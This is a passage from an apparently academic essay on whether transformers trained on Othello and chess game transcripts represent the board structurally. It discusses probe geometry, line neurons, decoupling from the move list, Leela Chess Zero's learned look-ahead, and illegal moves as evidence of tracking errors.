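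A probe of this kind can succeed without finding any structure. When Lee and colleagues gave it 64 dimensions for the 64 squares, it could assign each square its own dimension, and its directions almost exactly matched those of ordinary linear probes. They also built a version with eight row vectors and eight column vectors, but it does not test for the shared code, because it multiplies the row vector by the column vector, whereas the shared code adds them. The cosine between two such products is the cosine between their row vectors times the cosine between their column vectors. If the row vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the column vectors, the cosine is 0 for any two different squares, as in the separate code. When the row and column vectors had eight dimensions each, the vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, so the probe had only relabelled 64 separate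 directions.

A probe is more informative when it has too few dimensions for all the square vectors to be perpendicular, because the experiment can then show which squares it places close together. Lee and colleagues reduced the 64 vectors to 52 dimensions, and the probe still read 99% of squares correctly. They compared it with two baselines. The first was a probe of the same design trained on boards with randomly coloured squares, which shows whether the design alone produces a grid. The second used boards from real games but replaced the network's activations with an artificial code that gave every combination of square and state its own random vector. It shows how much of a grid arises from correlations between squares in actual play.

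For each square, the comparison takes as many of the nearest square vectors as the square has neighbours on the board. About 60% of these vectors belonged to true neighbours, compared with roughly 10% by chance, and most of the others belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. A second measure, taken over all 2,016 pairs of squares, is the share of the variation in the cosine between two squares' vectors that is explained by the number of rows and columns between them.

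| Source of the activations or boards | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | 0.54 |
| Random code, boards from real games | 0.24 |
| Randomly coloured boards | 0.03 |

Correlations between squares produce a fair amount of spatial structure even in a code with none built in. Othello-GPT's activations show more than twice as much, and the statistics of the games don't explain the excess. This is evidence that a relation in the network matches a relation on the board, and it addresses the doubt that Li and colleagues and Baldwin raised about their own results.

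The source of the extra structure is less clear. The artificial code contains only the contents of the squares, but Othello-GPT's activations also encode which discs have just flipped and which moves are likely to be legal. Both involve runs of neighbouring squares, so the grid in the probe might come from them rather than from the states of the squares. The angles are also between vectors that the probe learned under a limit its designers chose, while Baldwin's cosines are between directions in activation space.

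The overlap is also small compared with what separates the squares. The compressed probe summarises a board in 104 numbers (52 dimensions for squares times two for states). A fully separate code needs 128, two for each of the 64 squares, because two numbers are enough to distinguish a square's three possible states. If each square's vector were just the sum of a row vector and a column vector, the squares would span only 15 independent directions, and the code would need only 30 numbers. The network's code must therefore be much closer to the fully separate one, as we would expect when a probe can read every square and an experimenter can edit each one.

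Edits with the new probe changed the predicted moves almost perfectly, but so did edits with ordinary linear probes, and the two kinds of edit push the activations in very similar directions. So the success of the new probe's edits doesn't show that the network has separate vectors for squares and for states. Lee and colleagues say they don't claim the network represents the board in this form, and they leave open how the structure relates to the network's computation.

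### From one board to the next

A grid of squares is a snapshot, and a model of a game might also be expected to change as the game does. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a definition of a world model from which such a requirement can be built. They compare two routes from the world to a simplified model of it. In Othello, the direct route goes from a game in progress, $w$, to the position on its board, $\varphi(w)$. The other route writes out the game's moves, $\alpha(w)$, runs the early layers of the network on them, $f_1$, and decodes the activations with a probe, $g$. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same board:

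$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The functions $g$ and $\varphi$ must be simple, since otherwise almost any network would qualify. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute it directly from the input. With linear probes, the colours of the discs pass this test, but whether a square is empty does not, because a linear function can recover that from the list of moves.

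This definition covers states only and leaves the effects of actions for future work, but it extends naturally to moves. Let $U(b, m)$ be the board that results from playing move $m$ on board $b$, and let $T(z, m)$ be the inner state that follows state $z$ when the network receives $m$. The transition requirement is then

$$g(T(z, m)) = U(g(z), m)$$

The board decoded from the network's inner state after a move must match the board obtained by decoding the state before the move and applying the rules of Othello. In the opening discussed earlier, White's c5 flips the disc on d5, so after the network receives c5, its state should decode to a board with a white disc on d5.

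This equation holds almost automatically if the probe is accurate. If the probe decodes the board correctly before and after every move, the two decoded boards must differ exactly as the rules prescribe. The equation shows more than probe accuracy only if $T$ describes a process in the network that produces the new state from the old.

There is reason to doubt that Othello-GPT contains such a process, because its eight layers are too few to update the board move by move. A board decoded after the fifth layer at one move can influence the next move's activations only from the sixth layer on. The network seems to work out the board largely from scratch at each move, with help from its earlier computations. If so, the decoded boards follow the rules from move to move because each one is correct, much as accurate photographs of a game show its progress even though no photograph produces the next.

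An experimenter could test for a genuine update by editing the decoded board at one move, giving the network a further move, and checking whether the next decoded board follows from the edited one. In the edits described so far, both Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues changed the activations at the latest move and then looked at the network's prediction for the next move, so they didn't run this test.

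### Transitions in the network's predictions

Researchers have tested transitions more thoroughly through the models' outputs than through their internal states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats a game as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, implies that any two different states in the smallest such system allow different continuations. But the difference may appear only after many moves, so checking one predicted move at a time can miss it.

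"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" illustrates the problem with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability keeps no record of the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore look at longer continuations. Their compression test takes two openings that lead to the same board and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the continuations the network allows differ between them in the same way as the legal ones. Precision is the share of the network's differences that also exist under the rules, and recall is the share of the differences under the rules that the network reproduces. A third test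 replaces some of the network's moves with other legal ones, which they call detours, and counts how many games the network still completes legally. The table shows the results for the two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
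| Legal games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The predictions of the network trained on random games mirror the transitions of Othello very closely. This network treats two move sequences that reach the same board as equivalent, and it can continue from almost any legal position. The network trained on expert games does neither, although its top move is legal about 95% of the time in ordinary games.

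The score of 0.00 makes the expert network look somewhat worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, and one mismatch among 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair of openings. A network that predicts expert play should give low probabilities to legal but terrible moves. It may also reasonably make different predictions for the same board if the earlier moves show how good the players are. The test boards also came from random games, which are unlike anything in the network's training data. These objections apply less to the detour test, since the network only has to find one legal move at each turn. With one move in ten replaced, it completed just 5% of games legally.

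The same paper shows that a network can encode each place correctly while its predictions fail to fit any coherent map of how the places connect. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan. For the network trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the network passed the compression test for only half of the states. The street map they reconstructed from the routes it produced contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

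Othello-GPT's success with random games doesn't imply the opposite, that its inner states are connected as the boards are. A program that replays the whole game from the list of moves at every turn would score perfectly on all these tests without updating a stored board. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper rejects purely behavioural definitions of a world model for a similar reason, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing a model of the game.

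Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for signs of the rules in how the inner states change. They took the activation vectors after the fifth layer, $z_t$, and measured the length of the step from each move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The researchers compared the length of each step with the usual length at that stage in 2,000 legal games, then inserted illegal moves. Relative to normal, steps tended to be shorter after an illegal move than before it. A detector based on this change ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best, at 76%, on moves to empty squares that flanked no opposing discs, and worst, at 60%, on moves to occupied squares.

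So the inner states change differently when a move breaks the rules, as one would expect if their changes were somehow connected to the game's transitions. But a step's length shows only how far the state moved, and the transition requirement concerns where it ends up. An illegal move is also unusual input for a network that has received only legal games, and unusual input might disturb the activations whether or not they follow the board. Cao and colleagues describe the result as a correlation and leave for future work an experiment that pushes the activations towards an illegal move.

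## Does the network use those relations to choose legal moves?

A legal move in Othello must flank a line of opposing discs, so if a network almost always predicts legal moves, its predictions must depend on which squares form a line. Its later layers might identify these squares by using the similarity that Lee and colleagues measured between the directions for neighbouring squares. Alternatively, its weights might pick out the squares of each line individually, in which case the similarity would not affect its predictions.

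Researchers have found hundreds of neurons in Othello-GPT that respond to particular lines of squares. These neurons suggest that the network chooses legal moves mostly through its learned weights, but they don't show whether the resemblance between its internal representations and the board also helps it choose.

### A neuron for one line

Suppose that in the opening shown earlier, after White's reply on c5, d4 is white as well as d5. Black can play d6, because the white discs on d5 and d4 lie between d6 and the black disc on d3. In the network's coding, the four squares from d6 to d3 are "empty, yours, yours, mine".

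The MLP in each layer consists of 2,048 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activation vector $x$ by its own list of input weights $w$, number by number, and adds up the products. It becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x - \theta)$$

(The real network rescales $x$ first and uses a smoother function.) An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by $a$, to the activation vector, which can raise a move's score.

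Suppose that the activation vector is a sum of 64 vectors, one for each square, and that $u_{\text{d5, yours}}$ is the vector the network adds when d5 holds an opposing disc. Let all such vectors have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. A neuron can then detect the line with

$$w = u_{\text{d6, empty}} + u_{\text{d5, yours}} + u_{\text{d4, yours}} + u_{\text{d3, mine}}, \qquad \theta = 3.5$$

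The total $w \cdot x$ is simply the number of squares in the right state.

| d6 | d5 | d4 | d3 | Total | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yours | yours | mine | 4 | yes |
| empty | yours | mine | mine | 3 | no |
| empty | yours | empty | mine | 3 | no |
| empty | yours | yours | yours | 3 | no |

If d4 and d3 are both "mine", Black may still play d6, because the disc on d4 completes a shorter line. The network needs another neuron for that line, or a way to make this one respond to both lines.

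The calculation doesn't depend on where the four squares are. If the neuron had weights for a8 and g2 in place of d5 and d4, it would do the same sum and respond to four squares that have no joint significance in the game. Only the choice of directions the neuron gives weight to reflects the fact that d6, d5, d4 and d3 form a line. Training produced those weights because the line matters for legal moves.

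An ordinary Othello program works in a similar way. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out, a program might store a corner square at memory address 1000 and its neighbour at address 5000. The distance between the addresses means nothing, and the board's layout appears only in the rules that specify which addresses to check together.

### The neurons in Othello-GPT

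Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for line neurons in a network trained on random games. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs along a line that can make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for each square. They compared each neuron's activity with the real board in 60,000 positions, and found 610 neurons that were active almost exactly when the board contained one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal (an F1 score above 0.99). Neurons of this kind in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% under a looser standard that allowed F1 scores down to 0.9 and neurons that respond to patterns for several moves.

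When Lin and colleagues switched off line neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by 1.5% on average. The probabilities of other moves changed by 0.03%, so the effect was specific but small. Switching off line neurons in the last layer instead raised the probability of their move by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these last-layer neurons help to equalise the probabilities of legal moves. Moves in the training games were chosen at random from the legal ones, so a move that is legal through three lines should be no more probable than a move that is legal through one.

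The same study found that lines also matter earlier, when the network computes the colours of the discs. One neuron in the second layer becomes active after a move on a particular edge square if the next two squares in the column are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of the next three squares in that column towards the state they would have if the move had flipped them. This rule gives the wrong result if the move flipped discs only along other lines and some of these squares still hold the opponent's discs. Later layers then have to correct the error.

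Other neurons respond mostly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because moves on the edge become legal only later in the game. The network also gives higher scores to illegal moves next to an occupied square than to other illegal moves. A legal move must be next to an occupied square, but many moves that meet this condition are illegal. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network probably uses "a bag of independent heuristics", although they can't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

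In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search by training a decision tree to predict each neuron's activity. A decision tree makes a prediction by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether d5 is "yours". The trees could test the contents of any square, the latest move and which discs it had flipped, but they could apply at most four tests per prediction. In the sixth layer, they accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. Our line of four squares needs exactly four tests, so the trees can't fully describe a neuron that responds to a longer line. Some of the remaining neurons may follow equally simple rules, while others may contribute to something that no short rule describes.

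To test whether the rules matter, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns for each of the 60 playable squares, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. Either pattern made a move on the square legal. They switched off all the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern (the target line) and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other did.

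| Effect of switching off the neurons | Move legal through the target line | Move legal through the other line |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's score before softmax | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The neurons are therefore specific to particular lines as well as particular moves. The contrast was sharper for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases for the target line and 0.76% for the other. But even for the target line, the probability usually stayed above a tenth of its original value, so the network must have other ways to find the move, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

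### Which account the findings favour

The line neurons fit the view that the decoded square states are detectors and the weights determine which squares form a line. Different neurons handle different lines, even lines that lead to the same square. If the spatial relations exist only in these weights, they are at most what Ramsey calls tacit, and he denies that tacit information is represented.

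Singh and colleagues also replaced the well-described neurons, layer by layer, with their decision trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees receive separate facts about the squares and contain nothing that corresponds to an angle between two directions, so the network doesn't need the resemblance between directions at these points. The original neurons might still have relied on it, because a tree copies what a neuron responds to, not how the neuron computes its response.

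A later stage of a system can also discard similarities present in an earlier one. Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, discuss an area of the visual cortex in which similar colours produce similar patterns of activity. If the next stage keeps only the strongest signal, its responses to orange and red differ as much as its responses to orange and blue. An experimenter could still measure the similarity in the earlier area, but the brain would not use it. A line neuron that tests each square separately would likewise not use the similarities between the squares' directions.

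Place cells in the rat's cognitive map activate one another because of the connections between them, and Shea counts this co-activation as a relation that the rat can use. Co-activation holds between the place cells themselves, whereas two squares feeding the same line neuron is a fact about what a later stage of the network does with them. Shea excludes relations of the latter kind, since any lookup table would supply them.

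Another finding slightly supports the idea of shared processing. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on activations after the fifth layer to distinguish legal moves from several kinds of illegal move, including moves to empty squares that flank nothing. The probes used one direction per kind of move for the whole board and separated the kinds accurately, so the network seems to encode something about flanking in a similar way wherever it occurs. But many separate line neurons could contribute to the same direction, and the probes may partly detect a general reaction to unexpected moves.

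It is also unclear whether a shared procedure would be simpler for a transformer. A reader of Lin and colleagues' post pointed out in a comment that a check for a pattern in relative positions would still have to run separately everywhere the pattern might occur. The network has to run all these checks at once, so using one neuron per line may require no more resources than a shared procedure.

### Why editing squares does not settle the matter

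Suppose the directions for "yours" on d5 and d4 overlap, with a cosine of 1/2, while all the others are perpendicular. This overlap is larger than we should expect in Othello-GPT, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The neuron described above still works if we raise its threshold to 4.5. An opposing disc on d4 now adds 1.5 to the neuron's total, 1 through the weight for d4 and 0.5 through the overlap with d5.

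Compare a neuron that has no weight of its own for d4:

$$w = u_{\text{d6, empty}} + u_{\text{d5, yours}} + u_{\text{d3, mine}}, \qquad \theta = 3.25$$

An opposing disc on d4 adds 0.5 to this neuron's total only because the direction for d4 resembles the direction for d5. The total is 3.5 when every square in the line is right and at most 3 otherwise, so this neuron also detects the line. Unlike the first neuron, it depends on two directions being similar, which matches their squares being close together.

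If an experimenter edits d4 from "yours" to "mine", both neurons stop activating and the score for d6 drops. Edits to single squares therefore can't distinguish the two neurons. Lee and colleagues' edits to several squares at once can't either, because they change what the squares hold but not the angles between the squares' directions.

An experimenter could instead change the angles by giving every square a new direction, perpendicular to all the others, and check whether the network still finds legal moves. It would almost certainly fail, but so would a network that made no use of the angles, because its weights would still point along the old directions. The failure therefore wouldn't show that the network uses the angles.

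The experimenter could also adjust the weights to suit the new directions. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the activation vector from $x$ to $Ax$, then changing the weights from $w$ to $(A^{-1})^{\top} w$ gives

$$\left((A^{-1})^{\top} w\right) \cdot (Ax) = w \cdot x$$

Every neuron then receives the same total as before, whatever $A$ does to the angles. Any network would keep working after this adjustment, even one whose neurons rely on overlap, so we couldn't infer from success whether the original network relied on it. For example, the adjustment would give our second neuron a new weight of 0.5 for d4, which would replace the contribution from the overlap.

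Paßler and Doerig describe a similar-looking but more informative case. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to neighbouring parts of a scene tend to lie next to each other. If one of these cells moved but kept all its connections, nothing downstream would change, so the brain doesn't use the cell's location. That conclusion is sound because the connections stay the same, whereas in the network the experimenter has to change them to keep the behaviour constant.

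### A test that would separate the two

A better test would keep the weight each neuron gives to each square and vary only the overlaps. The table shows how much an opposing disc on d4 adds to each neuron's total under each change.

| Change to the network | Neuron with a weight for d4 | Neuron without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New perpendicular directions, old weights | 0 | 0 |
| New directions, weights adjusted to restore every total | 1.5 | 0.5 |
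| New directions, each square keeps its own weight | 1 | 0 |

Only the last change distinguishes the two neurons. The first neuron can still detect the line with a different threshold, but the second can't detect it with any threshold, because d4 no longer affects that neuron.

To run this test on Othello-GPT, an experimenter would first estimate the direction in which the network writes each state of each square. Probe directions can differ from these, so instead of using a probe, the experimenter could fit the activation vectors to the contents of all 64 squares together, which separates each square's contribution from those of its neighbours. The experimenter would then express the input weights of the later neurons and attention heads as combinations of these directions, plus a remainder unrelated to the squares. Finally, the experimenter would substitute new directions in both the activations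 and the weights, keep the amounts in each combination the same, and readjust the thresholds on a separate set of games.

The new directions should come in several versions. One would rotate all the old directions together, which preserves their overlaps and should do no harm if the method works. *MetaOthello* gives some reason to think such a rotation is feasible. It describes a network trained on two vocabularies for the same game, one with the square names scrambled. The directions for the two vocabularies were almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but a rotation raised the average to 0.98. When the researchers rotated the activations for one vocabulary to match those for the other, at any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves in the other vocabulary almost perfectly.

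A second version would remove the overlaps, and others would keep their sizes but assign more and more of them to the wrong pairs of squares. If the network played equally well with every version, its encodings of the squares would be detectors as far as these overlaps are concerned. If it made more illegal moves as the overlaps matched the board less well, it would be exploiting the similarity in Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's sense. Removing the overlaps isn't enough to show this, because the network might need some overlap regardless of which squares it connects.

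The network may well use the overlaps for rough rules but not for exact lines. Most squares have eight neighbours, and an overlap that reflects nearness would connect d5 with c5 and e5 as well as with d4. A neuron that relied on it would often respond to discs outside the line. But the same overlap would suit a rule such as "there is an occupied square nearby", which is close to what Lin and colleagues found in the scores for illegal moves. Experiments should therefore examine early predictions as well as final ones.

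This test concerns only overlaps, and the network might use some other relation. For example, it might apply the same operation to the code for any square to get the code for the square above it. An experimenter could look for a shared procedure like this by training a network on games in which the line from d6 to d3 never makes d6 legal, then presenting positions in which it does. A network with a separate neuron for each line would have had no chance to learn this one, so if the trained network predicted d6 anyway, it would have to be applying something it had learned from other lines.

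### Does play improve with the similarity?

Until someone runs such a test, the evidence consists of comparisons between networks and between layers. The trained networks in Li and colleagues' pictures have a clearer grid than the untrained one, and they also make far more legal moves. But training changes the rest of the network too, including the weights that use the information about the squares, so this comparison can't show that the grid helps the network choose legal moves.

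Comparing networks of different depths is slightly more useful. The best of Hazineh and colleagues' larger networks made legal moves 99.9% of the time, compared with about 95% for the smallest, although probes decoded the board from the first layer about equally well in all of them. The improvement must come from the additional layers, which may refine the board representation, use it better, or both. Hazineh and colleagues didn't measure the angles between the squares' directions, so we can't tell whether larger networks also match the board's layout more closely.

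The best measurement of similarity comes from Lee and colleagues, who report their main probe results for the seventh of eight layers. But edits to the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves in Hazineh and colleagues' experiments, and most line neurons that promote legal moves are in earlier layers. A clear grid so late in the network could be left over from a computation that has already finished. Measuring similarity at the fourth, fifth and sixth layers, and comparing it with the effect of edits at each, would show whether it is strongest where the network uses the board.

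One network in *MetaOthello* was trained on both standard Othello and a game where a move is legal whenever it touches a disc of the mover's colour, and flanked discs disappear from the board. After a rotation, the two games' probe directions had an average cosine above 0.90 in most layers, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The arrangement of the squares is thus much the same whether legality depends on lines or only on contact. This is weak evidence against the idea that the arrangement is a device for finding flanked lines, though a network that learns both games might reuse one arrangement even if it suits one of them better.

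None of these comparisons changes the similarity while keeping the rest of the network the same. Longer training would probably give a network a clearer grid, more reliable line neurons and fewer illegal moves, so all three would improve together even if the grid had no effect on the choice of moves.

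## Can the decoded board come apart from the moves played, and can it be wrong?

Gładziejewski's conditions require that a representation resemble its target, that this resemblance guide what the system does, that the system can use the representation when decoupled from the target, and that it can detect errors. On current evidence, Othello-GPT does poorly on the last two. Its decoded board depends on the list of moves at every step. The board can be wrong, but no experiment has shown that the network detects its errors.

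### Two kinds of decoupling

An inner state can be decoupled from its target weakly or strongly. In weak decoupling, the target is absent but some input still drives the state. For example, when a friend reads you the moves of a game over the phone, you can't see the board, and your idea of the position changes only when she reads another move. In strong decoupling, the system changes the state without new input, as when you stop listening and work out what would happen if Black played d6.

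Weak decoupling can't show that the decoded board is more than a set of detectors. Any network trained on transcripts is weakly decoupled, because it has no contact with a board, but a detector can also lack contact with its target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski give the example of bacteria that find oxygen-free water by responding to magnetic north.

Their account requires something closer to strong decoupling. Processes inside the system must have some control over how the structure changes, as they do in a satellite navigator, even though it constantly receives its location. Using the structure without any input is the clearest sign of this control, but their account doesn't require it.

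### A board recomputed at every move

Othello-GPT may have a little inner control. When it receives c5 in the opening shown earlier, its state for d5 changes from black to white, although d5 isn't in the input. The network's weights supply that consequence of the move. However, a cell that detects faces also computes something that isn't explicit in its input, so this is weak evidence for a map.

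It would be stronger evidence of a structural representation if the network used its earlier board to produce the next one. Ramsey's car with a groove works this way, since its new position depends on its old one. Othello-GPT seems closer to the version in which roadside beacons set the rudder, because it can use the whole list of moves at each step and has too few layers to update a board move by move. The comparison is imperfect because a list of moves doesn't directly give the colour of each disc.

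Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much chess networks depend on the list of moves. They gave each network the start of a game and the square from which the next piece would move, and checked whether it named a legal destination. One transformer could use the entire game, and another only the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves. They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed number of values from one step to the next and can't look back at the list.

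| Network | Legal destinations, 15,000 training games | Legal destinations, 200,000 training games |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, whole game | 74.0% | 97.7% |
| Transformer, latest 50 tokens | 69.5% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 93.4% |

A chess position almost always determines the legal moves, however it arose. A network that carried an accurate board forward would therefore have little use for old moves, yet the transformer did better when it had access to them. The LSTM must carry forward what it has computed about the position, so its 93.4% shows that a network can learn to do this fairly well from transcripts. The LSTM's board would be a better candidate for inner control than a transformer's, even though it is less accurate.

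Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their chess transformers became extremely unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. They infer that these networks don't use an abstract board state that is independent of the game's length. This inference is doubtful because the networks follow GPT-2's design, which learns a separate set of numbers for each position in the input, and training never adjusts the numbers for positions beyond the longest game. Even a transformer that represented the board perfectly through move 150 might fail at the same point.

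### Games that a network continues by itself

A network can also supply its own input if a program picks a move from the network's predictions, adds it to the list, and runs the network again. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 Othello games this way, choosing only the first move themselves. Every move was legal in 885 of the games, so a game's first illegal move came up roughly once in every 500 moves.

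Yuan and Søgaard had their models generate two moves at a time, which they present as a test of longer-term planning. Even after training on the full set of random games, GPT-2 made errors 5.2% of the time, far more than when it generated one move. The error rate was much lower in Cao and colleagues' games, which suggests that the errors don't come from having a model continue from its own moves. If the first move is already in the list of moves, the network only has to predict one more, so a legal second move doesn't require planning.

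Whether a self-generated game counts as decoupling depends on what we include in the system. If we include the program that picks the moves, the system controls how the board changes and follows no outside game. If we include only the network, the network still computes each board from the list of moves. It also can't use the board that d6 produces to decide whether to play d6, because d6 is already on the list when it computes that board. By contrast, a rat that plans runs through a route before setting off.

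Chess commentary comes closer to planning, because commentators describe moves that nobody has played. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that the general-purpose language models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely misplaced pieces in the current position. But when they wrote out variations without chess software, the moves eventually became inconsistent. Each move they write becomes input for the next, as in a self-generated game. We also can't tell from errors in the text whether an internal board was wrong.

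The board and the moves are most completely separated when researchers set the activations to a position that no legal game can reach. The network's predictions then follow the edited board. Although the experimenter causes this separation, it shows that the later layers can work from a board that the input never supplied, which a network would have to do in order to plan. Planning would also require some process within the network that produces such a board.

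An experimenter could look for that process by giving the network the moves d3 and c5, then testing whether any activations encode the position after d6, in which d5 is black again. Training on random games doesn't reward looking further ahead, because the legality of the next move depends only on the present position. Networks trained on games by strong players are more promising, because those players look ahead.

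### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The best evidence that a transformer can use future moves to choose its current one comes from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network scores every move in a position in a single pass through 15 layers, with a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares.

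The experiment used 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. Each has a single winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' turns. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activation vector for one square at one layer from the changed position into the run on the original. After the tenth layer, copying the vector for the third move's destination (h4 in the example) lowered the best move's probability from 50% to 13% on average. Apart from the first move's destination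 and the altered square, the most influential other square had less than a third of this effect on the scale the researchers used.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In over 10% of puzzles, zeroing one number in that head, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece type from carrying information away from the third move's destination, the effect was at least that large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

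The network might only detect a pattern in the current position, such as "a rook could give mate on h4". The result for the piece-movement heads is the hardest to explain this way, because it suggests that the network computes what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached. But the experiments concern particular squares and moves, and they don't show that the network constructs a complete future board. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, and they say they have no precise account of the algorithm.

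Two studies from 2025 extend these findings. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could identify the seventh only with low accuracy. In positions with two good lines, disrupting the activations on one line's squares often made the network switch to the other, so it seems to evaluate alternatives. But the effects varied greatly with the pattern of moves. Probes could find some information about the opponent's replies, yet changing the activations for those replies had no clear direct effect. A network that simulated the whole board move by move should use the replies too, so these results may reflect several specialised procedures.

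Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. The signs of look-ahead were similar to those in solved puzzles but somewhat weaker. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the late layers shifted towards safer moves. When they changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A network can therefore compute a good continuation and still choose another move.

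Leela receives the board as input, so none of this shows that a board can emerge from a list of moves. Its designers gave each square its own place in the network, together with information about which squares a piece could reach from there. Jenner and colleagues call their work orthogonal to the studies of board tracking. Leela does show that a transformer can use information about moves not yet played without writing them down first. Its training encourages this, because the network learns to match the results of a search through future moves. If a network trained on transcripts did the same with the board it had worked out, the decoded board would come much closer to meeting the decoupling condition.

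### Illegal moves as evidence of a wrong board

An illegal move doesn't prove that a network has the wrong board. The network may have tracked every piece correctly but not learned one of the rules, or a cruder heuristic may have overridden a correct calculation, much as the preference for safe moves did in Leela.

In an early study, Toshniwal and colleagues sorted illegal moves by likely cause. In 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game, they gave the network the starting square of the move actually played and had it predict the destination. Some of the illegal moves were impossible for the piece on that square, such as a knight's move by a bishop. Others were blocked by another piece or left the player's own king in check. The table gives the number of errors of each type for the standard transformer.

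| Training games | Impossible for that piece | Path blocked | King left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The first type is the best evidence of a tracking error, because a network that moves a bishop like a knight behaves as if a knight were there. Moves through blocked paths are less clear evidence, because the network might have lost track of the blocking piece or might not have learned that most pieces can't jump over others.

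Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They added the letter of the moving piece to some of the moves in the training games, but left the letters out of the test games. With 15,000 training games, impossible moves fell from 168 to 20, while blocked moves rose slightly, from 48 to 58. Training with the letters thus removed most of the errors that seemed to come from losing track of the moving piece. The letters also let the researchers prompt the network for a piece's location. Given the start of a game followed by "N", for knight, the network should give the square of a knight that can move. Networks trained this way on 200,000 games always gave a suitable square when the letter matched the kind of piece that moved next in the game.

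These tests infer the board from the network's output, whereas Balogh and Jelasity checked the decoded board directly. They induced illegal moves and measured what share of them were legal on the decoded board. The share was at most 19% for networks trained on the largest collections of games, but between 26% and 58% for networks trained on 500,000 games.

Both studies therefore suggest that tracking errors cause many illegal moves in poorly trained chess networks and few in well-trained ones. But some illegal moves will be legal by chance on a decoded board with several mistakes, and the poorly trained networks had less accurate boards. Checking each illegal move against boards with the same number of mistakes on other squares would show how much chance contributes to the percentages. The percentages also describe only the last layer's board, which may no longer affect the output.

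For Othello, edits provide cleaner evidence. After an experimenter turns d5 black in the activations, the board state is wrong because it doesn't match the real position, and this mistake leads the network to make illegal moves. An error that arises without an edit should look similar, with a wrong reading for a square and a move that fits that reading.

### Does the network register its own mistakes?

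In all these cases, a researcher compares the network's board with the correct one. Gładziejewski's condition is stricter because the system itself must detect the mismatch. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe how a brain could do this. An inner model predicts what the senses will detect, and any difference between the prediction and the actual signal measures the model's error and leads to a correction.

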